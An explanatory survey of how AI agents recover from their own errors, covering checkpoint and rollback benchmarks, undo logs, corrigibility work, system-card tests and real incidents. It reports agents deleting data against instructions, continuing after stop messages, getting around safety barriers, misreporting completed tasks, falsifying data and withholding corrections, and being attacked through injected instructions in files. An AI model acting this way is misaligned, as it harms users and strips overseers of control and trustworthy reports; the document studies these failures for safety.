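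Advice in the prompt has mixed effects. When given five sentences on handling timeouts, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash completed 67% of runs without duplicates, up from 59%, but the advice changed little for the three stronger models in that comparison. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested recovery advice on agents working in GitLab, a platform for software projects. Compared with a neutral reminder, the advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points in three comparisons, though missing results leave the last two inconclusive.

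Li estimates how much of the explained variation in duplicates comes from the model and how much from what the tool offers, such as keys and reliable reads. For faults that a check can resolve, 53% comes from the model and 30% from the tool. For late requests and redelivery, 8% comes from the model and 81% from the tool. These shares depend on which models and faults the study includes. Without the weakest models, the model's share for resolvable faults fell to 39%. The 8% probably also understates how much a very good model can help with late requests. GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer duplicates from them than most other models did, but the 8% also covers redelivery, where the choice of model makes no difference.

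When neither a check nor a key can resolve the uncertainty, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) recommends that the agent record the outcome as unknown or hand the task over rather than guess. In Limbo, agents rarely did this after causing a duplicate. They reported the task as completed in 90% of such runs, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain. A user whose agent had booked two cabs to Flat B would probably learn of the duplicate only when both drivers arrived.

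## Resuming a broken run and returning to a checkpoint

Unlike a timeout, a crash can leave an agent with no record of what it tried to do. Suppose the harness crashes after the agent has changed the calendar to Flat B and emailed Kaida, but before it has done anything about the cabs. A restarted agent can carry on from there if it can work out what has already happened. The other option is to return to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the environment, the agent's context or both.

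### Continuing from the live state

*ContinuityBench*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns existing benchmarks into tests of the first option. The harness runs each task whole, then breaks it off at set points and has an agent resume with one of three levels of information:

| Level | Information about the earlier work | In the flat viewing |
|---|---|---|
| h0 | None | The agent has to search the calendar, the sent mail and the list of rides |
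| h1 | A structured summary | "Calendar and email done, cabs still to change" |
| h2 | The summary and the full action history | Also every earlier tool call, including those for Flat A |

The original benchmark's checks decide whether the agent succeeds. The tests used τ-bench, AppWorld (tasks in simulated personal apps) and Terminal-Bench (tasks on the command line). Across GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, average success fell from 41.7% in uninterrupted runs to 28.0% in interrupted ones. The overall conditional recovery rate is therefore at most $28.0/41.7 \approx 67\%$, and it is lower if some tasks succeeded only when interrupted.

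The summary alone did better than the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is only weak evidence that the summary alone is better, because if the two were equally good, it would still win at least 11 times about 24% of the time. But adding the much longer history evidently gave no reliable advantage.

The logs contained three kinds of failure: "conversational frame drift", "recovery churn" and "over-steering from richer context". Going by the names, a restarted flat-viewing agent might greet the user as if the conversation had just begun, keep rechecking the calendar without dealing with the cabs, or follow the history so closely that it books another cab to Flat A.

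### Starting from a failed run

*Recovery-Bench* starts agents from runs that have already failed, whereas a run that breaks off may have been going well until then. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, describes the first version in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). Letta had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, kept the runs that failed, and had five other models take over from them.

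The five models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% in the recovery test. GPT-5 came first in recovery, though it scored only 20.2% on the original tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was best on the original tasks with 34.8%, came third in recovery.

The drop in the average probably overstates the damage from the failed runs. The two averages apparently cover different tasks, since only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed can appear in the recovery test. If GPT-4o mini solved 10% of the original tasks and the other models solved all of those too, their average on the remaining 90% would be $(26.3 - 10)/90 \approx 18\%$ even in a clean environment. The new ranking is harder to explain this way, because all five models faced the same tasks.

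Letta also varied what the new agent received. The altered environment alone lowered scores, adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered them further, and adding the full history lowered them most. This fits the ContinuityBench comparison, but these histories came from a weak model that had failed, so it is less surprising that they misled the agents.

These models are now several generations old, and the tasks have changed too. Several models score above 70% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without interruptions, but the best score on the first release of the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0 was about 34%.

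### Repairing a specific error

An agent can complete a task and still leave earlier damage in place. To measure the repair itself, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that open-weight models had made on their own. The errors come from simulated customer service (τ²-bench), scripted sequences of user requests (BFCL) and AppWorld. For each one, the harness restores the environment as it was immediately after the error. Twelve models continued from these states under four conditions:

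1. no help
2. a notice that an earlier action was wrong
3. the location of that action
4. a description of the error with guidance on repairing it

To recover completely, an agent must correct the error, damage nothing else and finish the task. In customer service, it must also tell the user about the error.

GPT-6.1 Sol did best, recovering completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with repair guidance, compared with averages of 2% and 5% across all models. For most models, being told that there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. In customer service, however, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate rose from 21% to 24%, 29% and then 34% as it received more help.

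Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of these 129 errors can't be corrected with the available tools, and they found no fix for another 57. On the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with guidance. Success in the task was a poor indicator of whether the error had been repaired. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own checks left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment.

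Dokme and colleagues also followed 30 BFCL runs step by step to see how long the agent could still correct its error. In 14 runs, it still could at the end. In nine, the error was impossible to correct as soon as the agent made it, though returning to a checkpoint from just before the error would have helped.

### What a checkpoint saves

How much a harness can restore depends on what it has saved. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems and found three main kinds of checkpoint:

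| What it saves | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the progress of the workflow | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files and running programs |
| Project files | Hermes, Cline | Running programs and files elsewhere |
| A whole sandbox (an isolated computing environment), including its running programs | E2B | Everything outside the sandbox |

None of them restores mailboxes, payment systems or other people's databases. If $c$ is the agent's context, $s$ the sandbox and $w$ the outside world, then even a complete checkpoint from step $k$, restored at step $t$, only achieves

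$$(c_t, s_t, w_t) \rightarrow (c_k, s_k, w_t)$$

After returning to a checkpoint, the agent continues in a combination of states that may never have existed together. Some designs add further mismatches. Cline lets the user restore the files without the task history, so the agent's context may describe edits that have been undone. LangGraph reruns all the steps after the checkpoint, including their tool calls, so if one of those steps booked a cab, the user may get a second one.

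### Returning with a memory of the failed attempt

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save the agent's context and its workspace folder together every time the model makes a decision. An agent that considers itself stuck can call a rewind tool:

1. The harness lists the checkpoints and describes what the agent did after each.
2. The agent picks one and writes a short memory of what it has learned, such as approaches that failed.
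3. The harness restores the context and the files from that checkpoint.
4. It adds the new memory and any earlier ones to the restored context, and the agent continues.

The harness takes the results of steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of repeating the tool calls, but the agent generates the later steps from scratch. If the agent had already booked a cab after the checkpoint, that booking stays in place and the agent may make a second one, as in LangGraph.

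In one task, an agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue some files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting and overwrote those six. Without a way to undo this, it created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. Restarting from scratch restored the originals but discarded the repaired library, and none of the 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the program, kept the repaired library and completed the task.

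Zhuang and colleagues built their own benchmark for this, MettleBench, with 82 long engineering tasks. Whenever the agent submits its work, it learns the first requirement that it hasn't met. The run ends if this is the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in three harnesses:

| Harness | Without rewind | With rewind |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 62.2 | 87.8 |
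| FnCallAgent | 58.5 | 81.7 |
| CodeAgent | 67.1 | 82.9 |

The researchers also continued each of 50 stuck runs both with and without rewind. The agent recovered in 8% of cases without rewind and 30% with it.

MettleBench probably favours rewinding, since many of its tasks involve operations that destroy data. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, rewinding gained only four of 89 tasks, raising the score from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting from scratch scored 70.8%. The feedback after each submission also helps the agent notice that it is stuck. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on such feedback, which an agent working in a user's inbox would not get.

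Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. In mini-SWE-agent, the success rate was 43.9% when the harness rewound the context but left the files alone, compared with 62.2% without any rewind. The rate was 51.2% when the agent kept no memory of the failed attempt, and 65.9% when the harness restored the files but not the context.

### Deciding when and where to return

AgentRewind leaves it to the agent to notice that it has gone wrong. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add a reviewer, which is the same language model with a different prompt. The agent can ask for a review, and the harness also schedules reviews at varying intervals. If the reviewer lets the run continue, it rates the urgency $\rho$ of the next review from 0 to 1, and the harness waits

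$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps. By default, $L_{\min}$ is 4 and $L_{\max}$ is 8, so an urgency of 0.75 leads to another review after five steps.

If the reviewer decides to go back, the model first picks out the stretch of the run that probably contains the cause of the failure. It then chooses the latest checkpoint in that stretch before the obstacle appears. Earliest-conflict rollback is also meant to keep as much of the run as possible, but it looks for conflicts with a changed request rather than the cause of a failure.

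The memory kept after a rollback contains the task's goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. Yu and colleagues leave out the current state because a note such as "the file is ready" may be false after the rollback.

They tested the method on household tasks described in text, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. The table compares its average success rate (%) with those of three baselines. GA-Rollback restores earlier states. Reflexion only has the agent record lessons from its mistakes.

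| Model | No recovery method | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 58.1 | 47.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 76.5 |

With two of the three models, GA-Rollback did worse than using no recovery method. It rolled back about three times per task in the science experiments, compared with about once for the new method, so it may often have abandoned work that was still useful.

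Reflection and rollback seem to work best together. In the science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without a recovery method, 70.5% with reflection alone, 69.4% with rollback alone, and 76.8% with both. The evidence for varying the interval between reviews is less clear. Compared with fixed intervals, varying intervals raised success from 69.0% to 76.8% when the agent could also ask for reviews, but lowered it from 74.5% to 72.3% when it couldn't.

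### Undo logs and abandoned versions

A harness can record how to reverse each action instead of saving the whole environment. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that repair faults in cloud services. An agent issues up to 20 commands, then checks whether the fault has become more severe by counting alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity. If it has, an "undo agent" reverses the commands, starting with the last. In the published version, the undo agent is a fixed procedure.

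The system rejects any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks with models such as GPT-4o, and its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. This rule would not suit the flat viewing, because it would forbid the agent to email Kaida.

A harness that abandons a plan also has to stop the old run from acting. Suppose the user changes the request while the model is still writing an order for a cab to Flat A. Aborting the run doesn't remove text already waiting in a queue. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this in vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers. Across 18 aborted requests, a total of 170 tokens from the old run still arrived after the replacement.

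Their system, RETIRE, gives each version of a run a number and rechecks that number just before any text leaves the server. It blocks the old version's output, then lets the new version reuse finished computation for the part of the prompt that both share. This shortened the wait for the new version's first token by a median of 17.1%, compared with aborting the run and starting from scratch. When the researchers replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated text got through. But the block comes too late if the harness has already sent the cab order.

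### What a rollback leaves in place

Restoring a sandbox doesn't unsend an email. Suppose the flat-viewing agent's calendar is a file in its workspace, while the email and cab services are outside. The agent has made its three original write actions, and Kaida has asked for Flat B. The harness now returns to a checkpoint from before the first write action:

| Part of the state | After the rollback |
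|---|---|
| Calendar | No viewing, as at the checkpoint |
| Kaida's inbox | Still contains the message about Flat A at 14:00 |
| Cab | Still due at 13:30 |
| Agent's context | No record of the email or the cab, unless the memory mentions them |

An agent that doesn't know about the old cab has no reason to cancel it. Agents in the AgentRewind experiment were in much the same position when their context was rolled back but their files were left unchanged.

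Memory can also mislead the agent here. Yu and colleagues' design treats the achievements of an abandoned attempt as history that may no longer hold. That is correct for the calendar entry, which the rollback has removed, but the cab booking still exists. A safer harness would log every write action on an outside system where a rollback can't erase the record. After a rollback, it would show the agent all the actions taken since the checkpoint, so the agent could check each one and compensate for it if necessary.

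*Always-On Agents*, the survey that calls rollback "the rarest capability", recommends linking each outside commitment to the stored information that authorised it. The old cab booking, for example, would be linked to the user's original request, so that a later agent could see why the cab was booked and that the reason no longer applies.

### Whether the score belongs to the model or the harness

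GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of MettleBench without rewind and 87.8% when it could rewind to a checkpoint. Among seven models without rewind, Qwen3.7-Max did best, completing 73.2%. GPT-5.4 therefore beat that score only when it had access to checkpoints.

Harnesses affect ordinary scores too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% in a harness called Terminus 2 and 66.3% in Gemini CLI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same in both. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports results for each combination of model and harness. But the leaderboard it builds from these results lists only each model's best combination, which favours models that people have tried in many harnesses.

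A score earned with checkpoints belongs to the combination. The harness restores the files, but in AgentRewind the model decides when to go back and where to, and writes the memory. To separate these contributions, a benchmark could run every model in the same harness in three ways:

1. without checkpoints
2. with checkpoints that the model uses as it sees fit
3. from a return point that the tester has chosen

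Comparing the first two shows how much the checkpoints help that model, and comparing the last two shows how much it loses by returning at the wrong time or to the wrong place. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests agents that operate graphical interfaces. For each failed run, it fixes a return point in advance, rebuilds the environment by replaying the recorded actions up to that point, and lets the agent continue five times. It reports how often at least one of up to five attempts succeeds. With several attempts, this rate indicates what the model could achieve after a good return, but it overstates what a single return would achieve.

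Dokme and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the harness corrected the error itself, so the model only had to finish the task without undoing the correction. The model still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs, which shows that a harness can't make up for every mistake a model makes.

Models can also be trained to recover from failures. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) saved the environments in which Qwen3.5-9B had failed, had a stronger model repair them, and trained the smaller model on about 6,000 successful repairs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model made 16 attempts from each state selected from its more recent failures. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8% in an ordinary harness without rollback. Some of this gain may come from general practice with terminal tasks, since TMax-9B, a model of the same size without this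 recovery training, scored 27.2%.

A fair comparison also has to count attempts. In a sandbox, a rollback lets the agent retry with almost no consequences, so a score with checkpoints is closer to pass@k than to pass@1. That is reasonable for files, because the rollback erases the changes from abandoned attempts. But if an agent emails Kaida in each of three attempts, she receives three messages, and the benchmark should count all of them even if only the last attempt remains in the agent's context.

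## Why the ability to correct earlier actions matters for safety

In the flat-viewing example, a failed repair means that the user loses a cab fare and Kaida makes a wasted trip. Agents with access to databases, mailboxes and company servers can make far more harmful mistakes. In both cases, the damage depends on how soon someone notices the mistake and how much of it can still be reversed.

### How delay turns an error into harm

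Agents have low error rates, but they do so many tasks that some errors are likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a simulation in which the model redid the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitoring program flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. A company that gave such an agent 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six flags. Some actions that were right when the agent took them will also become wrong later because instructions change.

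If some errors are bound to happen, the expected harm from an action is roughly

$$E[\text{harm}] = p\,(h\,t + L + c)$$

where $p$ is the probability of an error, $h$ the harm per minute while the error stays in place, $t$ the time until someone has repaired it, $L$ the part that no repair can reverse, and $c$ the cost of the repair. Most safety testing aims to lower $p$. Monitoring and a working stop command lower $t$, and $L$ and $c$ depend on the tools and on how well the agent uses them.

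In practice $L$ also grows with $t$. Suppose the flat-viewing agent misreads the original request and arranges everything for Flat C instead of Flat A, with the viewing at 14:00 and the cab at 13:30:

| The user notices | Kaida | Cab |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A second message corrects the address before she has made plans | Free cancellation |
| At 13:25 | She may be on her way to Flat C | Cancellation for a fee |
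| At 14:10 | She is standing outside Flat C | The user has paid for the ride |

The agent has made the same error in every row.

If the user writes "stop" at 13:00 and the agent obeys, the cab it has already booked will still arrive at 13:30. She can cancel it herself, but only if she knows about it, and an agent that has worked for an hour may have changed hundreds of things. A human's correction is therefore much more useful if the agent stops and then repairs what it has done, or at least lists its changes.

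Stopping when told to and undoing earlier actions can conflict. An agent that keeps acting after a stop message to clean up looks just like one that ignores the message. The safest rule is probably for the agent to stop all write actions, report which effects are still outstanding, and repair them once the user agrees. Operations that are dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a database, need an exception, but the harness designer can decide in advance how those should end.

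### Corrigibility and reachable states

Before agents like these existed, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) defined a corrigible agent in *Corrigibility* as one that cooperates with what its developers regard as a corrective intervention. They expected corrigibility to be hard to achieve because shutdown would keep an agent from reaching almost any goal, which gives it a reason to resist. In their formal version, the agent follows one utility function normally and another after someone presses a shutdown button, and it should neither prevent the press nor cause it. None of the solutions they examined was fully satisfactory.

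Their main concern was what a system does after the intervention. Repairing what it did beforehand is an additional requirement, and an agent can fail to meet it while obeying every instruction. Most failures in recovery tests look like this and show no sign of resistance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, deal with the effects themselves. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it makes other states harder to reach:

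$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the state in a comparison case where the agent does nothing, $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. An agent with this penalty would prefer a cab it can cancel for free to a slightly cheaper one it can't cancel.

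The choice of comparison case mattered a great deal. In one example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty is based on a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted, where the vase breaks, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this. The example matters for recovery tests because returning the environment to how it would have been is sometimes the wrong thing to do.

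### OpenAI's tests of destruction and reversal

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) include a test that comes close to measuring repair as a safety property. The test covers coding agents in workspaces that the user or another agent is changing at the same time. OpenAI says destructive actions are particularly common when an agent has to revert files or clean up, so it trained its models to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting a simulated user's work.

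| Model | Avoidance of destruction | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The avoidance score measures how well the model avoids accidentally destroying data and preserves the user's changes. The other two scores come from long, deliberately difficult runs in which the model has to undo its own work.

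Avoiding damage and reversing it are evidently different skills. GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destruction, but it almost never reverted its own changes perfectly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on avoiding destruction, but it preserved the user's work in only 57% of the reversion runs. The two sets of runs differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't directly measure how risky reverting is, but it is consistent with OpenAI's remark about clean-up.

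The cards don't define "perfect reversion" exactly, but the description suggests that it requires leaving the user's work intact. If so, GPT-5.4 reverted its own changes perfectly in $0.18/0.53 \approx 34\%$ of the runs in which it preserved the user's work, and GPT-5.5 did so in $0.52/0.57 \approx 91\%$. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's improvement was in removing its own changes, since the two models preserved the user's work at similar rates.

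Another result from the GPT-5.5 card may help explain this. When OpenAI compared the two models on its staff's coding tasks, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work were its own. An agent that makes this mistake will revert the user's changes when it undoes its own.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) changed the test. It now measures whether a model can complete a task without overwriting changes that the tester has inserted, and it no longer gives the reversion scores:

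| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correct result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined score is an improvement on the avoidance score, since an agent that did nothing would score 1.00 on avoidance. It shows that in 39% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the task without overwriting anything. The small drop in avoidance from GPT-5.5 may have to do with prompting, because OpenAI had previously given its models extra instructions to be cautious but now relied on training alone. Without the reversion scores, we can't tell whether GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5's 52%.

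The model safety chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card no longer includes this test. OpenAI reports a new one for dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, which often work long enough for their permissions to change. Each of the 49 episodes contains one task and one change partway through, such as a withdrawn permission. The agent responded correctly in 45 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. These numbers are small enough that an agent that ignored one permission change in ten would still have a $0.9^{17} \approx 17\%$ chance of passing all 17. OpenAI gives pausing actions that are no longer authorised as an example of a correct response, and gives no separate score for reversing what the agent had already done.

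### Noticing the danger too late

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks, each with a hidden hazard. In 289 tasks, a file or tool output contains malicious instructions. In 186, the request is harmless but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database to change one table. In the other 241, something in the workspace warns against carrying out the request directly.

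The verifier checks the commands the agent ran as well as the changes to the environment. A language model can add violations that the fixed rules missed, but it can't remove any that the rules found. An agent that resets the wrong database therefore still counts as harmful, even if it then restores the database from a backup. The ARE Verifier similarly fails self-corrected errors.

Even the safest model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of runs, excluding those in which the agent was incapable of the task or refused needlessly. GPT-5.4 followed with 63.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 was worst with 84.7%. Newer models may do better, and the tasks are far more hazardous than ordinary work, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm in daily use.

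These results are more informative about when agents recognise a danger. Over all 716 tasks, Opus 4.6 finished safely in 31.0%, refused for good reason in 7.7%, and was unable to do the task or refused needlessly in 14.5%. The remaining runs, about 335, were harmful. In 9.0% of these, or about 30 runs, the agent stopped for safety reasons after it had done harm, which Hu and colleagues call late refusal. This was the highest rate among the 13 models, 11 of which had rates of 2% or lower.

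Once harm has happened, a late refusal is still better than carrying on. An ability to repair the harm would be most useful at this point, because the agent has just realised that something is wrong. In the other 300 or so harmful runs, the ability to undo would have helped only if someone else had noticed the problem.

A second model that monitors the agent can sometimes do this. In a test with destructive actions, GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions in its reasoning more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI notes that this made them easier for a monitor to detect. However, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour overall than that of earlier models, though a monitor that also sees the agent's actions should still catch many highly destructive ones.

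### What happened in four incidents

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told it to make no further changes, the agent deleted the production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one anyway and recovered it.

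The deletion was reversible, but the agent wrongly said it was not. Had Lemkin believed it, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or given up on it, as if no backup existed. An agent's ability to recover therefore depends partly on knowing what it can undo, but the recovery tests seldom score what the agent tells the user about this. Replit later announced that it would separate development databases from production ones, a change to the tools rather than the model.

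The second incident, reported in February 2026, is about stopping an agent. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval. By her account, it began deleting emails anyway and continued after she sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, until she reached the computer it was running on and ended the process. She thought the inbox had been too large for the model's context, and that the harness had lost her original instruction when it compressed the conversation.

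If that explanation is right, the agent didn't decide to disobey, because the instruction was no longer in the model's context. The failed stop messages are the more serious problem. A stop sent as an ordinary message works only if the harness delivers it in time and the model follows it. The harness can remove both dependencies by carrying out the stop command itself and refusing any further tool calls.

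No test described here reproduces this case, but OpenAI has measured how models react when something other than the user blocks them. In one test, after a second model rejected a command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the barrier was a warning or an access error in the environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, but an agent that tries to get around these barriers may also try to get around a stop message.

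OpenAI's own staff had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). According to OpenAI's published summary, the agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, ended the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that work on one of the machines might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

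In this case the stop worked and the agent admitted the damage, but the unsaved work was permanently lost. Asking one question before the first deletion would have prevented the loss.

After the release of GPT-5.6, users reported deleted files too. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot from one user, Shumer, who had given the agent full access to his computer. In it, the agent runs a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the bin. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, this had happened in "a handful" of cases. The model had tried to redefine the variable that names the user's home directory, apparently to use a temporary directory instead, and had accidentally wiped the real home directory. This happened when the agent ran with full access and without a sandbox, which would have limited the damage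 to a copy of the files.

### Objections to relying on repair

Undoing an action can destroy other people's work. The virtual machines were lost in a clean-up. GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of the runs that tested reversion. Suppose the user of the flat-viewing agent has also booked a cab for her mother at 13:30. An agent that cancels "the 13:30 cab" from memory may cancel her mother's by mistake.

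This is a good reason to test reversal and preservation together, as OpenAI did until GPT-5.5. Agents still need to make repairs, because a cab booked under the old plan will come if nobody cancels it. The harness can reduce the danger by recording the booking number of everything the agent creates. The agent can then repair only what is on that list and ask about anything else. If someone has built on the agent's work in the meantime, the people affected should decide what happens to it.

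Another worry is that an agent hides its errors when it fixes them without telling the user. If it enters an appointment at the wrong time and then corrects it, the user never learns that it misreads times and may trust it with payments next. The better an agent is at reverting its changes, the fewer traces it leaves, and it could use the same skill to conceal misconduct.

Some evidence suggests that models don't always admit what they have done. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. OpenAI reports that in some cases the model repeated the false claims when asked about them later, or withheld corrections. Astra's rate is very low, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. But Apollo warns that low rates are weak evidence here, because Astra often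 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

The remedy is to keep the record of an error separate from its repair. The harness can keep a log that the agent can't edit, and a benchmark can require the agent to report what went wrong, as SecondChance does in its customer service tasks. Users won't want a message about every corrected typo, so a short list at the end of the task is probably enough for errors that nobody else saw.

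Easy rollback might also encourage risk-taking. People may give an agent more access if they believe they can reverse whatever it does, and the agent may check less before it acts. OpenAI mentions the related possibility that models sometimes behave carelessly because they mistake a real environment for a toy one. This objection is hard to assess because the experiments with checkpoints mainly compared how many tasks the agents completed. A tester could run the same tasks with and without an undo tool and count the risky actions in each case, including those the tool can't reverse.

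Some extra risk would be fine in a sandbox, where trying something and rolling it back is often the easiest way to find out whether it works. The danger is that agents may carry the habit over to actions with effects outside the sandbox, which no checkpoint covers. Extra confidence is justified only for actions that the harness has reversed in tests.

For irreversible acts, prevention is the only remedy, and no amount of skill at recovery will change that. How far prevention can go is visible in a test that OpenAI ran in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome (%), with and without a policy that tells it when to ask the user for confirmation:

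| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The policy made a large difference for Sol but only a small one for Astra, which was already more careful. Destructive actions almost disappeared, and most of the remaining outcomes were transactions, messages and disclosures of data. An agent can sometimes compensate for a purchase, but it can't take back a message or a disclosed secret.

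The objection is therefore right about a large share of the remaining errors. But prevention and repair need much of the same knowledge. An agent that asked before every write action would be useless, so it has to choose when to ask. To decide whether to ask before booking a cab, it has to know whether it can cancel the booking. Repair can also limit the consequences of an act that nobody can reverse. An agent that has sent a password to a stranger can't unsend the message, but it can get the password changed before the stranger uses it.

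The strongest objection to treating recovery as a separate subject is that recovery may improve with general capability. If so, developers will get better recovery anyway, and a recovery score only duplicates what other benchmarks measure.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models cause less harm and get better at reverting their actions. In SABER, the two strongest models caused the least harm. But DeepSeek-V3.2 caused more harm than the older DeepSeek-V3 (79.6% against 72.4% of the runs that count) while failing fewer tasks, presumably because an agent that gets further has more chances to do damage. Among three Qwen3.5 models, the harm rate fell only from 78.6% for the one with 9 billion parameters to 73.4% for the one with 397 billion. Reversion didn't improve steadily with newer models either. GPT-5.3-Codex was worse at it than GPT-5.2-Codex, and the jump in scores with GPT-5.5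 came after OpenAI had begun to train for it. That training coincided with general progress, so these scores don't show how much each contributed.

Even if recovery closely tracked capability, anyone deciding whether to connect an agent to a mailbox would still need to know how well it recovers. In SecondChance, even the best model rarely recovered completely without help. Failures to recover also matter more in more capable agents, because people give them more access. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than the less capable GPT-5.5, and suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence was partly why.

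### One agent cleaning up after another

All of this assumes that the agent that made the mistake also repairs it. That agent is a poor choice for the repair if it has lost its record of what it did, misunderstood the task or deliberately acted against its user. An informal proposal for a benchmark called CleanupBench would therefore test whether a second agent can find and stop harmful actions that a rogue agent has started on a computer system, and undo their effects.

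Recovery-Bench and SecondChance already place agents in environments that another model has damaged, but in both the damage is unintentional. A rogue agent might have scheduled a program to run next week, created an extra account or altered the logs. Finding these changes is more like investigating a break-in than fixing a wrong booking, and the agent doing the repair would need to determine when it has found them all.

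The task may be trivial if the second agent has complete logs and can inspect every program the first one ran. Running each case with complete logs, incomplete logs and logs containing false entries could test this. The verifier would also need a list of the damage to count what the agent missed and which legitimate items it removed. The score would also have to reflect how long the agent takes, because a program that copies data to an outside server does more harm every minute it runs.

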